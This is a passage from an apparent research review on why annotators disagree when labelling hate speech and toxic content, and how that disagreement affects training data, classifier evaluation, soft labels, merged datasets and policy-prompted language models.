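| Unclear text | One takes it as a welcome, the other as sarcasm | A little: a rule can cover doubtful cases, but context helps more |
| Gap in the definition | Both see a hint about crime, but the guidelines don't say whether hints count | A lot: one rule settles it |
| Different values or experience | Both see the hint, but only one thinks it does any harm | Some: a rule can impose one standard without changing anyone's opinion |
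| Mistake | One reads only the first few words | Very little: training and checks work better |

Published classifications of the causes of disagreement differ slightly. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) surveyed research on toxic comments and grouped the causes under differences between annotators, problems with the comment, unclear task descriptions and randomness. They also distinguished between disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more context, time or expertise and disagreement that remains because people hold different opinions.

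*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) lists remedies for different causes of disagreement. It suggests feedback, retraining or removal for annotators who don't follow the instructions, and better instructions or categories where the instructions leave the answer open. It also suggests better instructions or categories where judgements depend on annotators' values, which makes sense only if the researcher wants everyone to apply one standard.

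Some disagreements have more than one cause. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a slur that the insulted group may have reclaimed. Whether the post is hateful depends on who wrote it, but annotators often can't see that and have to guess from experience. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, distinguish meaning that readers can infer from cues in the text, such as a sign of sarcasm, from meaning that depends on their own assumptions. Guidelines can teach people to look for cues, but the asylum comment has hardly any. Sang and Stanton also found that the age and personality of 170 annotators were related to their judgements, although each person judged only one hateful post and one neutral one.

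### Counting the causes

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, tried to measure how common each cause is. They recruited 1,061 people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa. After reading definitions and examples, five people from each country labelled each of 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. The majority decided their country's label for each post. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts.

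Two of the researchers then took 400 of the 692 disputed posts and chose the most likely reason for each dispute. They attributed 44.3% of these disputes to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. For example, they attributed the dispute over "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" to sarcasm.

These percentages don't show how much a better definition would help. The researchers used Sandri and colleagues' 2023 classification, which has no category for gaps in the instructions. Its "ambiguity" category is for ambiguity in the text and includes reported speech, while its "subjectivity" category includes swearing. Guidelines can contain rules on both reported speech and swearing, so some of these disagreements may have come from the definition.

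The reasons are also guesses. Nobody asked the annotators why they had chosen their labels, and the two researchers initially agreed only moderately on the reasons (κ = 0.56). *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that in Sandri and colleagues' scheme, personal bias is inferred from a text's topic, without any information about the annotator.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) has better evidence, because its annotators explained their own disagreements. Three experts each described the main toxic implication of Reddit comments and answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned. For 47 English comments, each expert then reviewed their answers alongside the others'. All three had originally agreed on 34% to 82% of these comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside cases where different answers were equally correct, at least 72% of comments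 had no real disagreement for each question. The experts attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different but defensible interpretations.

Many of the differences between equally correct answers came from the design of the task. The writer of one comment doubted claims that an earthquake was God's punishment for Turkey, and also criticised President Erdoğan. One annotator described the harm to Muslim Turks, and the others described the criticism. Letting people record two implications would have removed that disagreement. The sample is small, though, and includes only comments that all three annotators had agreed were toxic by implication. People may also be generous when they judge their own disagreements.

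In HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines 950 posts on which the workers disagreed. For 405 of these (43%), nobody chose "normal", so the only dispute was between hateful and offensive. The paper also compares the words highlighted by pairs of workers who chose different labels for one of these 405 posts. In 73% of pairs, the two workers shared at least 30% of their highlighted words, and in 58% they shared at least half.

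Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the workers disagreed because they had different thresholds for hate, not because they misread the posts. The overlap in the words they highlighted is some evidence against carelessness, but people can highlight the same words and understand them differently. Two annotators could both highlight "never felt safer" in the asylum comment, one reading it as sincere and the other as sarcastic. Where different thresholds cause the disagreement, detailed rules should help, as they seem to have done in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

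### How much depends on nationality and other groups

People in the same country also disagreed with each other in Lee and colleagues' study. Agreement (α) within a country ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. This matters for comparisons between countries, because the label chosen by a majority of five people can easily change if a different five take part.

The researchers checked for this by forming random groups of five annotators from all the countries. Two random groups gave the same label about 81% of the time, compared with an average of 78.8% for two countries. Nationality accounts for only about two percentage points of the average disagreement, and many of the disputed posts would probably have divided random groups too. Agreement varied between pairs of countries. Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0% of posts, while Australia and the United Kingdom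 agreed on 83.7%. But the researchers recruited Singaporeans through a different platform from everyone else, so part of that gap may come from the kind of people who use it.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked how much polarisation, if any, researchers can trace to groups of annotators. To measure polarisation, they plot a comment's ratings as a bar chart, find the largest rise between neighbouring bars when moving outwards from the tallest, and divide that rise by the tallest bar's height. Scores range from 0 for a single peak to 1 for two equal, separate peaks. If a comment scores high overall but low when women's and men's ratings are scored separately, gender explains at least some of the split.

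The researchers then looked for subgroups of at least three annotators with a score of 0. In two datasets with about five or six labels per comment, some comments had no such subgroup, no matter how they divided the annotators. They call this "inherent" polarisation. In two datasets of chatbot conversations, with roughly 70 to 120 annotators each, every conversation had at least one such subgroup.

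This difference may be due almost entirely to the number of annotators. Five ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 allow only 16 subgroups of three or more, and all of them score above 0. Among 70 people using a five-point scale, at least three must have given the same rating, and those three form a subgroup that scores 0 however the others rated the comment. This is a good reason not to look for group differences with five labels per comment. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos find that about 20 are enough, because further annotators add little precision.

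They also compared real demographic groups with random groups of the same size. Ethnicity had a statistically significant effect in three of the four datasets and gender in two. On a scale from −1 to 1, most of the significant effects were smaller than 0.15 in either direction. The largest, 0.53 for transgender annotators, is based on only 31 cases. The effect for African American annotators was slightly negative in one chatbot dataset and positive in the other. Demographic groups matter, but someone's gender or ethnicity is a poor predictor of how they will label a particular comment.

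### A relabelling with almost no agreement

In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) relabelled 1,600 texts from two datasets, one on sexism and one on misogyny. They recruited 43 workers in the United Kingdom through Mechanical Turk, gave them the relevant parts of the original guidelines and collected up to 23 labels per text. Agreement between the workers was barely above chance (α = 0.02).

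The majority vote matched the original label for 70.8% of texts. Answering "no" for every text would have matched 78%, because that share of the original labels was negative. The new majority labelled 31% of the texts sexist or misogynistic, compared with 22% originally.

Attitudes could explain some of the disagreement. Workers who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely to call a text sexist, while those who scored high on support for social hierarchies or hostility to feminist demands were less likely to. A difference between men and women was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. These results are fragile because there were so few workers, and those with very high authoritarianism scores didn't differ detectably from those with moderate ones.

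A difference in strictness can't produce an α of 0.02 by itself. Suppose all annotators rank the texts in the same order, from least to most sexist. Half mark the worst 20% as sexist, and the other half mark the worst 60%. Two annotators from different halves disagree on 40% of the texts, yet α for the whole group is 0.58. For α to fall almost to zero, annotators must also disagree about which texts are worse, or give answers that have little to do with the texts.

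Carelessness is therefore a serious possibility. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers may provide unreliable data, and accepted only those with at least 500 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. But workers with good records may still not have read these particular guidelines. The platform and country can't fully explain the disagreement, because Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group also consisted of UK-based Mechanical Turk workers and reached a κ of 0.78. However, that study used different posts, rules and workers, and the quality of work on the platform may have changed between the two studies.

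The guidelines may also have depended on unwritten training, but new annotators can reveal this only if they seriously try to apply what is written. Jiang and colleagues wanted to preserve different perspectives, so they don't treat low agreement as a failure, but their data can't show how much of the variation reflects those perspectives and how much is noise.

### What annotators think of the group

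Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, tested whether people's opinions of a group affect how they label posts about it. They asked American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants, women and liberals, for friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. The participants then read a definition of hate speech and labelled 56 posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, seven about each group. The researchers excluded 371 people who failed checks of whether they understood the definition, which left 857.

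People applied the hate label more often to posts about groups they rated as more intelligent. Each extra point on the eight-point scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, so someone who gave a group the highest rating would apply about 23% more of them than someone who gave it the lowest. Each extra point was also associated with 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Ratings of warmth, which combined the other three traits, had no clear effect.

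The participants had all seen the same definition, which covers attacks on the dignity of any group, but they did not apply the same standard to every group. The study can't prove that the stereotypes caused the labels, since some other attitude might influence both. If the stereotypes did cause them, many of these disagreements would be errors under a prescriptive standard, even though they come from sincerely held opinions.

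Training may change the pattern. Davani and colleagues also analysed labels from 18 trained research assistants, whose agreement was low (κ = 0.23). Like the untrained participants, the assistants disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups associated with competence, but they also gave those posts fewer hate labels. The comparison is indirect because the researchers estimated stereotypes from how words occur together in Wikipedia instead of asking the assistants for their own opinions.

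### Reflecting on experience before labelling

If experience affects what people notice, reminding them of that experience might change their labels. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Activating the Annotator* with 104 people in Canada and the United States. The researchers wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion and gender that could pass as ordinary opinion but might seem hostile to someone from the group concerned. Each participant labelled the ten posts on one topic, using a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful".

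Before labelling, 60 of the participants read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. A language model then interviewed them about their connection to the subject and turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without these steps. Both groups included people with direct experience of the topic and people recruited because they had none.

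| | With the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| "Clearly harmful" ratings | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Spread of ratings (entropy, at most 2.32 bits) | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Agreement (α) | 0.066 | 0.111 |

The interview made people more likely to see harm, but they agreed less with each other. For posts about gender alone, some people's ratings rose and others' fell, so the average hardly moved but the spread increased. In a sample of written explanations, 51% of the interviewed group's referred to the writer's own experience, group membership or familiarity with such arguments, compared with 21% of the other group's. The effect on harm ratings was somewhat larger among people recruited for having no direct experience. Many of them drew on something the recruitment questions had not covered, such as class or where they grew up.

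Participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply, reasonably, that this should have made the ratings more alike, but if only some participants acted on the guess, it would also have spread the ratings out. Both α values are so close to zero that the difference between them means little by itself, and the posts were chosen to divide people. Still, the experiment suggests that what annotators do just before they start might change how they label, and researchers rarely record this.

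### Experts and crowd workers

Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, compared three experts' labels with crowd workers' labels for 39 threads from banned Reddit forums. Both groups marked comments that inappropriately targeted a person or group, then chose the kind of target. The figures are κ values averaged over pairs of annotators.

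| Label | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Comment targets someone | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Thread contains such a comment | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Target: race, ethnicity or nationality | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Target: religion | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Target: other | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The experts agreed more on whether a comment targeted someone and on most kinds of target. Religion was an exception, but each expert marked fewer than two comments on average as targeting religion, so that score is very uncertain. Even the experts had low agreement on "Other", as with the residual categories in other datasets.

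The experts, who also wrote the paper, had refined the guidelines over several rounds of discussion, but two of them still agreed on only about 79% of comments. Barbarestani and colleagues found six sources of these disagreements, including sarcasm, missing context, what counts as "targeting", and what makes it "inappropriate". The last two concern the main terms of the definition, which the experts had written themselves.

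A crowd majority agreed with the experts' combined labels at a κ of 0.58. Two individual experts agreed at the same level on average, although combining labels makes agreement easier by removing some individual differences. For a simple decision, a majority of five crowd workers may therefore be a reasonable substitute for an expert. It is less clear that either group is right about harm, since someone can know the guidelines well without knowing how a remark affects the people it is about.

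### Error or information

Researchers who treat disagreement as error can point out that a moderation policy needs one answer, because the outcome for identical posts shouldn't depend on which annotator's opinion the classifier learned. Much disagreement also disappears when annotators check their work, as it did for Schouten and colleagues' experts. Some sincere opinions are also prejudices that a platform has no reason to preserve in its decisions. For example, an annotator might overlook abuse of Muslims because of a low opinion of Muslims.

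On one view, annotators' conflicting labels show who recognises harm and who doesn't. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) argues that researchers should measure disagreement about offensive language and not discard it. It contrasts this with disagreement in tasks like labelling parts of speech, which more often comes from unclear guidelines. Majority voting can hide knowledge that few annotators have. If one annotator in ten recognises a coded insult, a random panel of three will include at least two such people less than 3% of the time, so the gold label will almost always be "not hateful", even when an annotator who recognises the insult is certain.

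The first side's best reply is that this knowledge belongs in the guidelines. Once someone has explained the code, the guidelines can include its meaning, and the label no longer depends on who is on the panel. This is more reliable than hoping a classifier will learn the code from a few dissenting labels. But someone has to notice the insult first, and researchers who keep only the majority label may discard the only sign of it.

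Even when a dataset keeps each annotator's labels, some of them may be uninformative. To check for this, annotators could label some comments again a few weeks later without seeing their earlier answers. If someone gives the same answer twice, and people with similar experience agree, the label probably reflects a real view. Frequent reversals suggest guessing, although Zhang and colleagues note that people's beliefs can also change over time. A test like this would make Jiang and colleagues' data much easier to interpret.

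Researchers can't settle whether a post is hateful by asking one member of the targeted group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, starts from the hypothesis that members of the same community often disagree about whether a post containing a slur is hateful. Researchers need several annotators from a community to find out how it is divided, and the work may harm those annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues, who favour recruiting them, say that researchers should at least pay them properly, warn them about the content, make participation voluntary and provide mental-health support.

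## What the labels do to training data and classifiers

The guidelines aren't used in training, so an unclear category affects the classifier only through the annotators' labels. Some of the resulting errors disappear when there are enough labels, but the classifier learns the rest.

### From scattered labels to an unstable boundary

If five annotators split three to two over the sarcastic asylum comment, the majority label does not show the split. This can happen with most of the items in a category. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a set of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement score of 92%. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but they were unanimous on only 1.3%. About three quarters of the tweets labelled hate speech therefore had at least one dissenting vote.

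The result of a close vote also depends on who took part. If 60% of potential annotators would call a comment hateful, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will still label it "not hateful" 32% of the time.

The problem is worse for a rare category. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments are mocking support. Each of three annotators recognises a mocking comment 60% of the time and wrongly gives the label to 5% of the other comments, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote will put about 201 comments in the category, close to the true count. But only about 130 of these are mocking support, and the other 70 or so real cases are in other categories. A second panel of equally good annotators would also produce about 201 examples, but the two lists would share only about 84 comments.

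Two classifiers trained on these two lists would probably agree about obvious cases, but they would often disagree about comments near the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to another. Many sarcastic comments are near this boundary. More examples would help, provided they are varied. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman and Murthy (2021) tested existing classifiers on broader forms of hate than earlier datasets contained and found that they were much less accurate.

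### Random slips and shared misreadings

Whether extra annotators help depends on why people mislabel a comment. The table gives the chance that a majority vote is right in two invented cases. In the middle column, every annotator understands the category but makes a random mistake one time in five. In the last column, 60% of all potential annotators would take a sarcastic comment literally every time.

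| Annotators per comment | Random slips | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% |
| 101 | practically 100% | 2% |

Five annotators are usually enough to outvote random mistakes, but when most annotators misread a post in the same way, each extra annotator makes the wrong label more certain. This is a realistic danger with sarcasm. In Oprea and Magdy's study, the crowd's majority vote missed 30% of the tweets that their writers had meant sarcastically.

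Training a classifier on many examples can also average out random labelling errors, but not errors that most annotators share. If a dataset contains hundreds of similar sarcastic comments and a fifth are mislabelled at random, the classifier that best fits the data will still treat such comments as sarcastic. If most annotators took them all literally, the best-fitting classifier will treat them as literal. Agreement scores don't detect a shared misreading. Only a clearer rule, more context or better-informed annotators can correct it.

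### Five versions of one labelling screen

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how changing the labelling task affects classifiers trained on the labels. They selected 3,000 English tweets from an existing dataset to include some that earlier annotators had agreed on and some they had disagreed on. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of the task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and labelled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet received three labels in each version.

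The researchers trained BERT, the older language model that Vidgen and colleagues also used, on 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. They trained it separately on each version's labels, ten times with different random starting points. The test labels came from all five versions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that the classifier got right, so guessing scores 0.5.

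| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
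| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The share of hate speech labels rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, although the tweets and definitions were the same. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because people felt they had finished after ticking one box. Asking about hate speech second instead of first lowered its share by one or two percentage points. Tiredness may explain some of the difference in the last two versions, where people went through all their tweets twice.

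The effect on accuracy was small, and classifiers trained and tested on the same version's labels did no better than those tested on another version's. When tested against labels from the single screen, classifiers scored lower than average on offensive language and highest on hate speech.

For hate speech, the majority labels from any two versions agreed at an α of only 0.48 to 0.60, but the predictions of the classifiers trained on them agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, as expected if training averaged out many random labelling errors. For offensive language, however, training did not remove a consistent difference in how people had used the single screen. Classifiers trained on labels from the single-screen version agreed with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75, while those from the other four versions agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90.

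Kern and colleagues varied the structure of the labelling task but kept the definitions the same. Their experiment shows that a seemingly trivial change to the task can affect a classifier trained on the labels, but it can't show what effect rewording the definitions would have.

### What happens when the definition changes

No published experiment seems to have given randomly chosen annotators different definitions of hate speech and then trained a classifier on each set of labels. The available evidence covers only parts of that process.

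Wessel and colleagues varied definitions of media bias but did not train a classifier on the results. For three of their four kinds of bias, ratings changed most for articles near the middle of the scale, while clear cases were fairly stable. If hate speech behaves the same way, a new definition will mostly change the labels of comments close to the decision boundary.

In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) checked whether classifiers follow the definition behind their training data. They noted what the definitions of six datasets include and exclude, such as stereotypes or attacks on men. They then trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on simple sentences, expecting at least 80% accuracy. Most classifiers failed on several points that their dataset's definition explicitly mentions.

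Some of the classifiers' failures came from the training data. In one dataset, whose definition excludes white people as targets, 746 training examples containing the word "white" were labelled hateful and 394 were not, largely because white supremacists use the word. The classifier trained on this dataset wrongly flagged remarks about white people as hate speech, probably because it had learned to associate the word with hate. Another dataset's definition includes men, but annotators had labelled "men are trash" hateful in one post and harmless in two similar ones. The classifier trained on that dataset often missed attacks on men.

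Among the six datasets, those with similar definitions did not produce classifiers that worked better on each other's comments. A shared definition is therefore poor evidence that two classifiers will behave alike. Definitions may still matter, since the datasets also differ in size, source and the share of hateful posts.

Giving a classifier a definition can change many of its predictions while barely changing its accuracy score. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compared moderation models' predictions with and without a dataset's definition. Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of predictions, depending on the model and dataset. In one case, 19.1% of predictions changed, but macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts each class equally, moved by only 0.7 percentage points because the definition corrected about as many errors as it introduced.

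### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Researchers normally test a classifier against gold labels. If annotators split three to two on a comment, a classifier that matches the majority counts as correct, although 40% of the annotators would disagree. Gordon and colleagues wanted a score that reflects how many people would agree with each decision. They also did not want to penalise a classifier for annotators' slips, so they had to separate slips from settled opinions.

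Their method relies on people who labelled the same comment more than once. Suppose an annotator departs from their usual answer with probability f. Two answers to the same comment will then differ with probability 2f(1 − f), so the rate at which people contradict themselves gives an estimate of f. The researchers applied this to 1.8 million online comments that annotators had labelled for toxicity. Where between 55% and 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of 0.176. For a comment that six people out of ten called toxic, the share with a settled opinion that it is toxic is then:

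(0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

Removing the slips raises the majority from 60% to 65% but leaves a large minority. The researchers did this for every comment and compared the classifier's decisions with these individual opinions. The table shows the results for a real classifier and an imaginary one that always matches the majority. Precision is the share of "toxic" decisions that are right, and recall is the share of toxic labels that the classifier finds. ROC AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one.

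| | Real classifier, against majority labels | Real classifier, against individual opinions | Perfect majority classifier, against individual opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

A classifier can predict every majority label correctly and still have low recall when measured against individual judgments. In a small example, ten people judge each of 100 comments. Ten comments get seven "toxic" judgments each, and the other 90 get one each. A perfect majority classifier flags only the first ten comments, so it matches 70 of the 160 "toxic" judgments, a recall of 44%.

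Gordon and colleagues present the last column as the best that any classifier could achieve. Recall is an exception, because a classifier can always find more toxic comments by flagging more, and the real classifier's recall is slightly above the figure in that column. But no classifier that gives one answer per comment can agree with everyone when opinions differ. Some other tasks have less of this problem. A perfect majority classifier would match 99.7% of settled opinions on which sense of a word a sentence uses, compared with 62.6% on whether a news article is credible.

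The correction is approximate. On comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, it closed only 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on people's usual answers. The result also depends on the method used, since a variant for datasets without repeated labels gives the perfect majority classifier a recall of 0.62 instead of 0.49.

Scoring a classifier against individual annotators' opinions also makes sense only if those opinions are worth matching. If a platform has a written policy and a third of annotators misapply it, a classifier that follows the policy will score badly because it disagrees with them. The method therefore suits descriptive annotation better than prescriptive annotation.

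Low agreement between annotators does not set a fixed limit on a classifier's accuracy. Two people who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on only 68% of comments. A classifier that has learned the right answers will match each of them 80% of the time, and will almost always match the majority vote of many such people.

### Dropping the disputed comments

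Researchers can quickly raise agreement by deleting the items on which people disagreed. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, did this for H-VLI, a dataset of images with text in which the hate often depends on the combination of the two. Annotators labelled 8,438 items with a Fleiss's κ of 0.59. The researchers then discarded 2,593 items (31%) because annotators had not reached a consensus, and another 276 because the consensus differed from the item's intended meaning. κ for the remaining 5,569 items was 0.94.

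The score rose without any change to the definitions or the annotators' answers. It now describes a different, easier set of items, so the increase can't be evidence that the categories are clear. Some of the material had already passed a similar filter, because the researchers took real images and captions only from cases on which the annotators of an earlier dataset (κ = 0.15) had been unanimous. Annotators agreed with each other about the 276 removed items but not with the intended meaning, so some may have been shared misreadings.

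Filtering out examples that annotators disagree on is reasonable if the aim is to compare models on questions with clear answers, since a wrong gold label penalises the better model. Losing those examples is more serious for H-VLI, which is meant to test whether models can detect implicit hate, because people are likely to disagree most about the subtlest examples.

Dropping disputed comments from the test data also makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clear comments and 65% of disputed ones, and 30% of comments are disputed. It is right 86% of the time overall but scores 95% on the filtered test. Gordon and colleagues object to filtering on these grounds, since a deployed classifier still has to deal with the disputed comments.

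A researcher can avoid this by filtering only the training data, or by reporting accuracy on clear and disputed comments separately. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls it a "gross oversimplification" to repair datasets by minimising disagreement. It recommends recording whether the disagreement comes from the annotator, the data or the context. Knowing the source is more useful for revising a definition than a high κ on the comments left after filtering.

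### Keeping the disagreement in the labels

A soft label lets a researcher train on disputed comments without treating them as unanimous. If three of five annotators call the asylum comment hateful, a majority label pushes the classifier's output towards 1, while a soft label pushes it towards 0.6. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) reports that Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, uses soft labels, so a text that three of ten annotators find toxic gets a training label of 0.3.

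A platform still has to decide whether to remove a comment, but it can use these outputs to choose a threshold or to send everything between 0.4 and 0.6 to a moderator. Soft labels are crude when there are few annotators, though, because three people can produce only four different values. A soft label of 0.4 also can't show whether two people in five reliably see the sarcasm or all five were guessing.

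Models of individual annotators can help separate consistent differences between annotators from random slips. If the same people keep noticing sarcasm, a model can learn to predict their answers, but it can't predict random slips. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which teams had to predict either the soft label for each item, the answers of each annotator, or both. It was the third in a series called Learning with Disagreements. The 2023 competition included hate speech, while the 2025 one used sarcasm, irony and two tasks about whether sentences match or follow from each other.

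The sarcasm data has about 7,000 replies that people rated from 1 to 6, and the irony data has about 19,000 replies in nine languages with yes-or-no labels. The table compares the winning system with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data. Lower figures are better.

| | Winning system | Most common answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, soft labels (average distance in scale points) | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
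| Irony, soft labels (sum of the errors in the two shares) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, individual ratings (error as a share of the scale) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Irony, individual labels (share wrong) | 29% | 32% | 50% |

The winning system's predictions of individual sarcasm ratings were off by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. The gains on irony were slight. The predicted share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. Only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline at predicting individual irony labels. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators, 506, made this harder.

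The three highest-ranked systems overall predicted each annotator's answers and then combined them into soft labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second by giving a language model ten examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winning team also found such examples very helpful, while demographic information about annotators made almost no difference. Another team's system, however, improved when it used nationality and ethnicity. On the whole, people's labels on other comments seem to predict their answers better than their demographics do, which fits the weak demographic effects that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found.

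Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well these systems predict the answers of new annotators. A platform would need such predictions to know how its users will react, since hardly any of them will have labelled comments for it.

### Merging datasets with different categories

Because hateful examples are scarce, researchers often combine datasets, but category names don't reliably show which categories match. According to *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022), "abuse" in one German dataset corresponds to "hate" in an English one. Categories with the same name can also differ, as in *AHA-Memes* and *Latent Hatred*, which treat sarcasm in opposite ways.

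Merging all labels into two classes avoids comparing detailed categories, but it can change what "hate" means. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen datasets under "hate" and "neutral", and counts merely offensive posts as hate in three of them. The paper warns that this may inflate recall on datasets with broad categories. Keeping the detailed categories can leave some with very few examples. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) found 44 types of hate in its combined datasets, one of which contained four tweets. It grouped these into six types and left out the smallest categories.

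In *Improving Hate Speech Classification with Cross-Taxonomy Dataset Integration*, Fillies and Paschke (2025) used a classifier to find mismatched categories in two English datasets. They combined the datasets' label sets into one hierarchy, trained the classifier on the larger dataset, then applied it to the smaller one and compared its predictions with the human labels.

The smaller dataset labelled 301 posts as attacks on people of colour. The classifier put almost none of them in that category and assigned 88% to "black". The researchers had placed the two categories at the same level of the hierarchy. To correct this error, they made "black" a subcategory of "people of colour" and retrained the classifier, without relabelling any posts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.03 to 0.94 for "people of colour".

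"LGBT+" was harder to fix. The researchers had classified it as a movement, but the classifier labelled 82% of these posts as attacks on gay people, under sexuality, and 17% as attacks on trans people, under gender. The smaller dataset combines both in one category, which doesn't fit in any single place in the hierarchy. Fillies and Paschke say their method could not resolve this mismatch in definitions. They also had to discard the smaller dataset's "other" category because they couldn't tell from its name what it contained.

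They then trained the classifier further on the smaller dataset, using human labels where they existed and the classifier's own predictions to fill most of the gaps. On a separate set of YouTube comments, its F1 score for hate speech rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Correcting the hierarchy had left the score at 0.73, so the improvement came with the extra training and may be due more to the additional data than to the shared categories. The YouTube comments were labelled only "hate" or "no hate", so the higher score can't show whether the merged categories work.

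The classifier's near-perfect scores for recognising hate on its own data are even less informative, because all the hateful examples came from the two main datasets and all the harmless ones from Fillies et al.'s Discord messages. The classifier could have separated them by learning how teenagers write on Discord.

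## When language models apply the definitions

A language model can be given a definition directly, whereas a classifier trained on labels learns it only from the labelled examples. A moderator puts a written policy and a comment in a prompt, and the model labels the comment as breaking the policy or not. If the moderator adds a sentence about sarcasm to the policy, the next label can change without new annotators or retraining.

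### From labelled examples to written policies

OpenAI's earlier moderation system worked in the older way. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how the company designed categories, had people label text with them and trained a classifier on the results. Hateful content had four subcategories:

- H2: threats or calls for violence.
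- H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements.
- H0.a: neutral statements that mention a group's identity.
- H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation that the writer goes on to discuss.

Only the first two counted as undesired. The scheme therefore clearly covered derogatory stereotypes, but the published outline has no rule for sarcasm or for changing the subject.

Markov and colleagues say that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement, though they give no figures. At Yahoo, by contrast, κ fell by almost half when annotators moved on to labelling types of abuse. But the two H0 subcategories work as rules for hard cases. An annotator who is unsure about a quoted insult can see in the list that quotations don't count. And someone who confuses H1 with H2 still correctly labels the text as hateful.

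Threatening hate made up only 0.017% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled, so auditors would have learned little about it by checking labels at random. For each category, they checked ten texts that annotators had assigned to it and ten that the classifier rated as probably belonging to it. Earlier versions of the classifier nevertheless rated the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. The classifier was never given the instructions, which would have ruled out that label.

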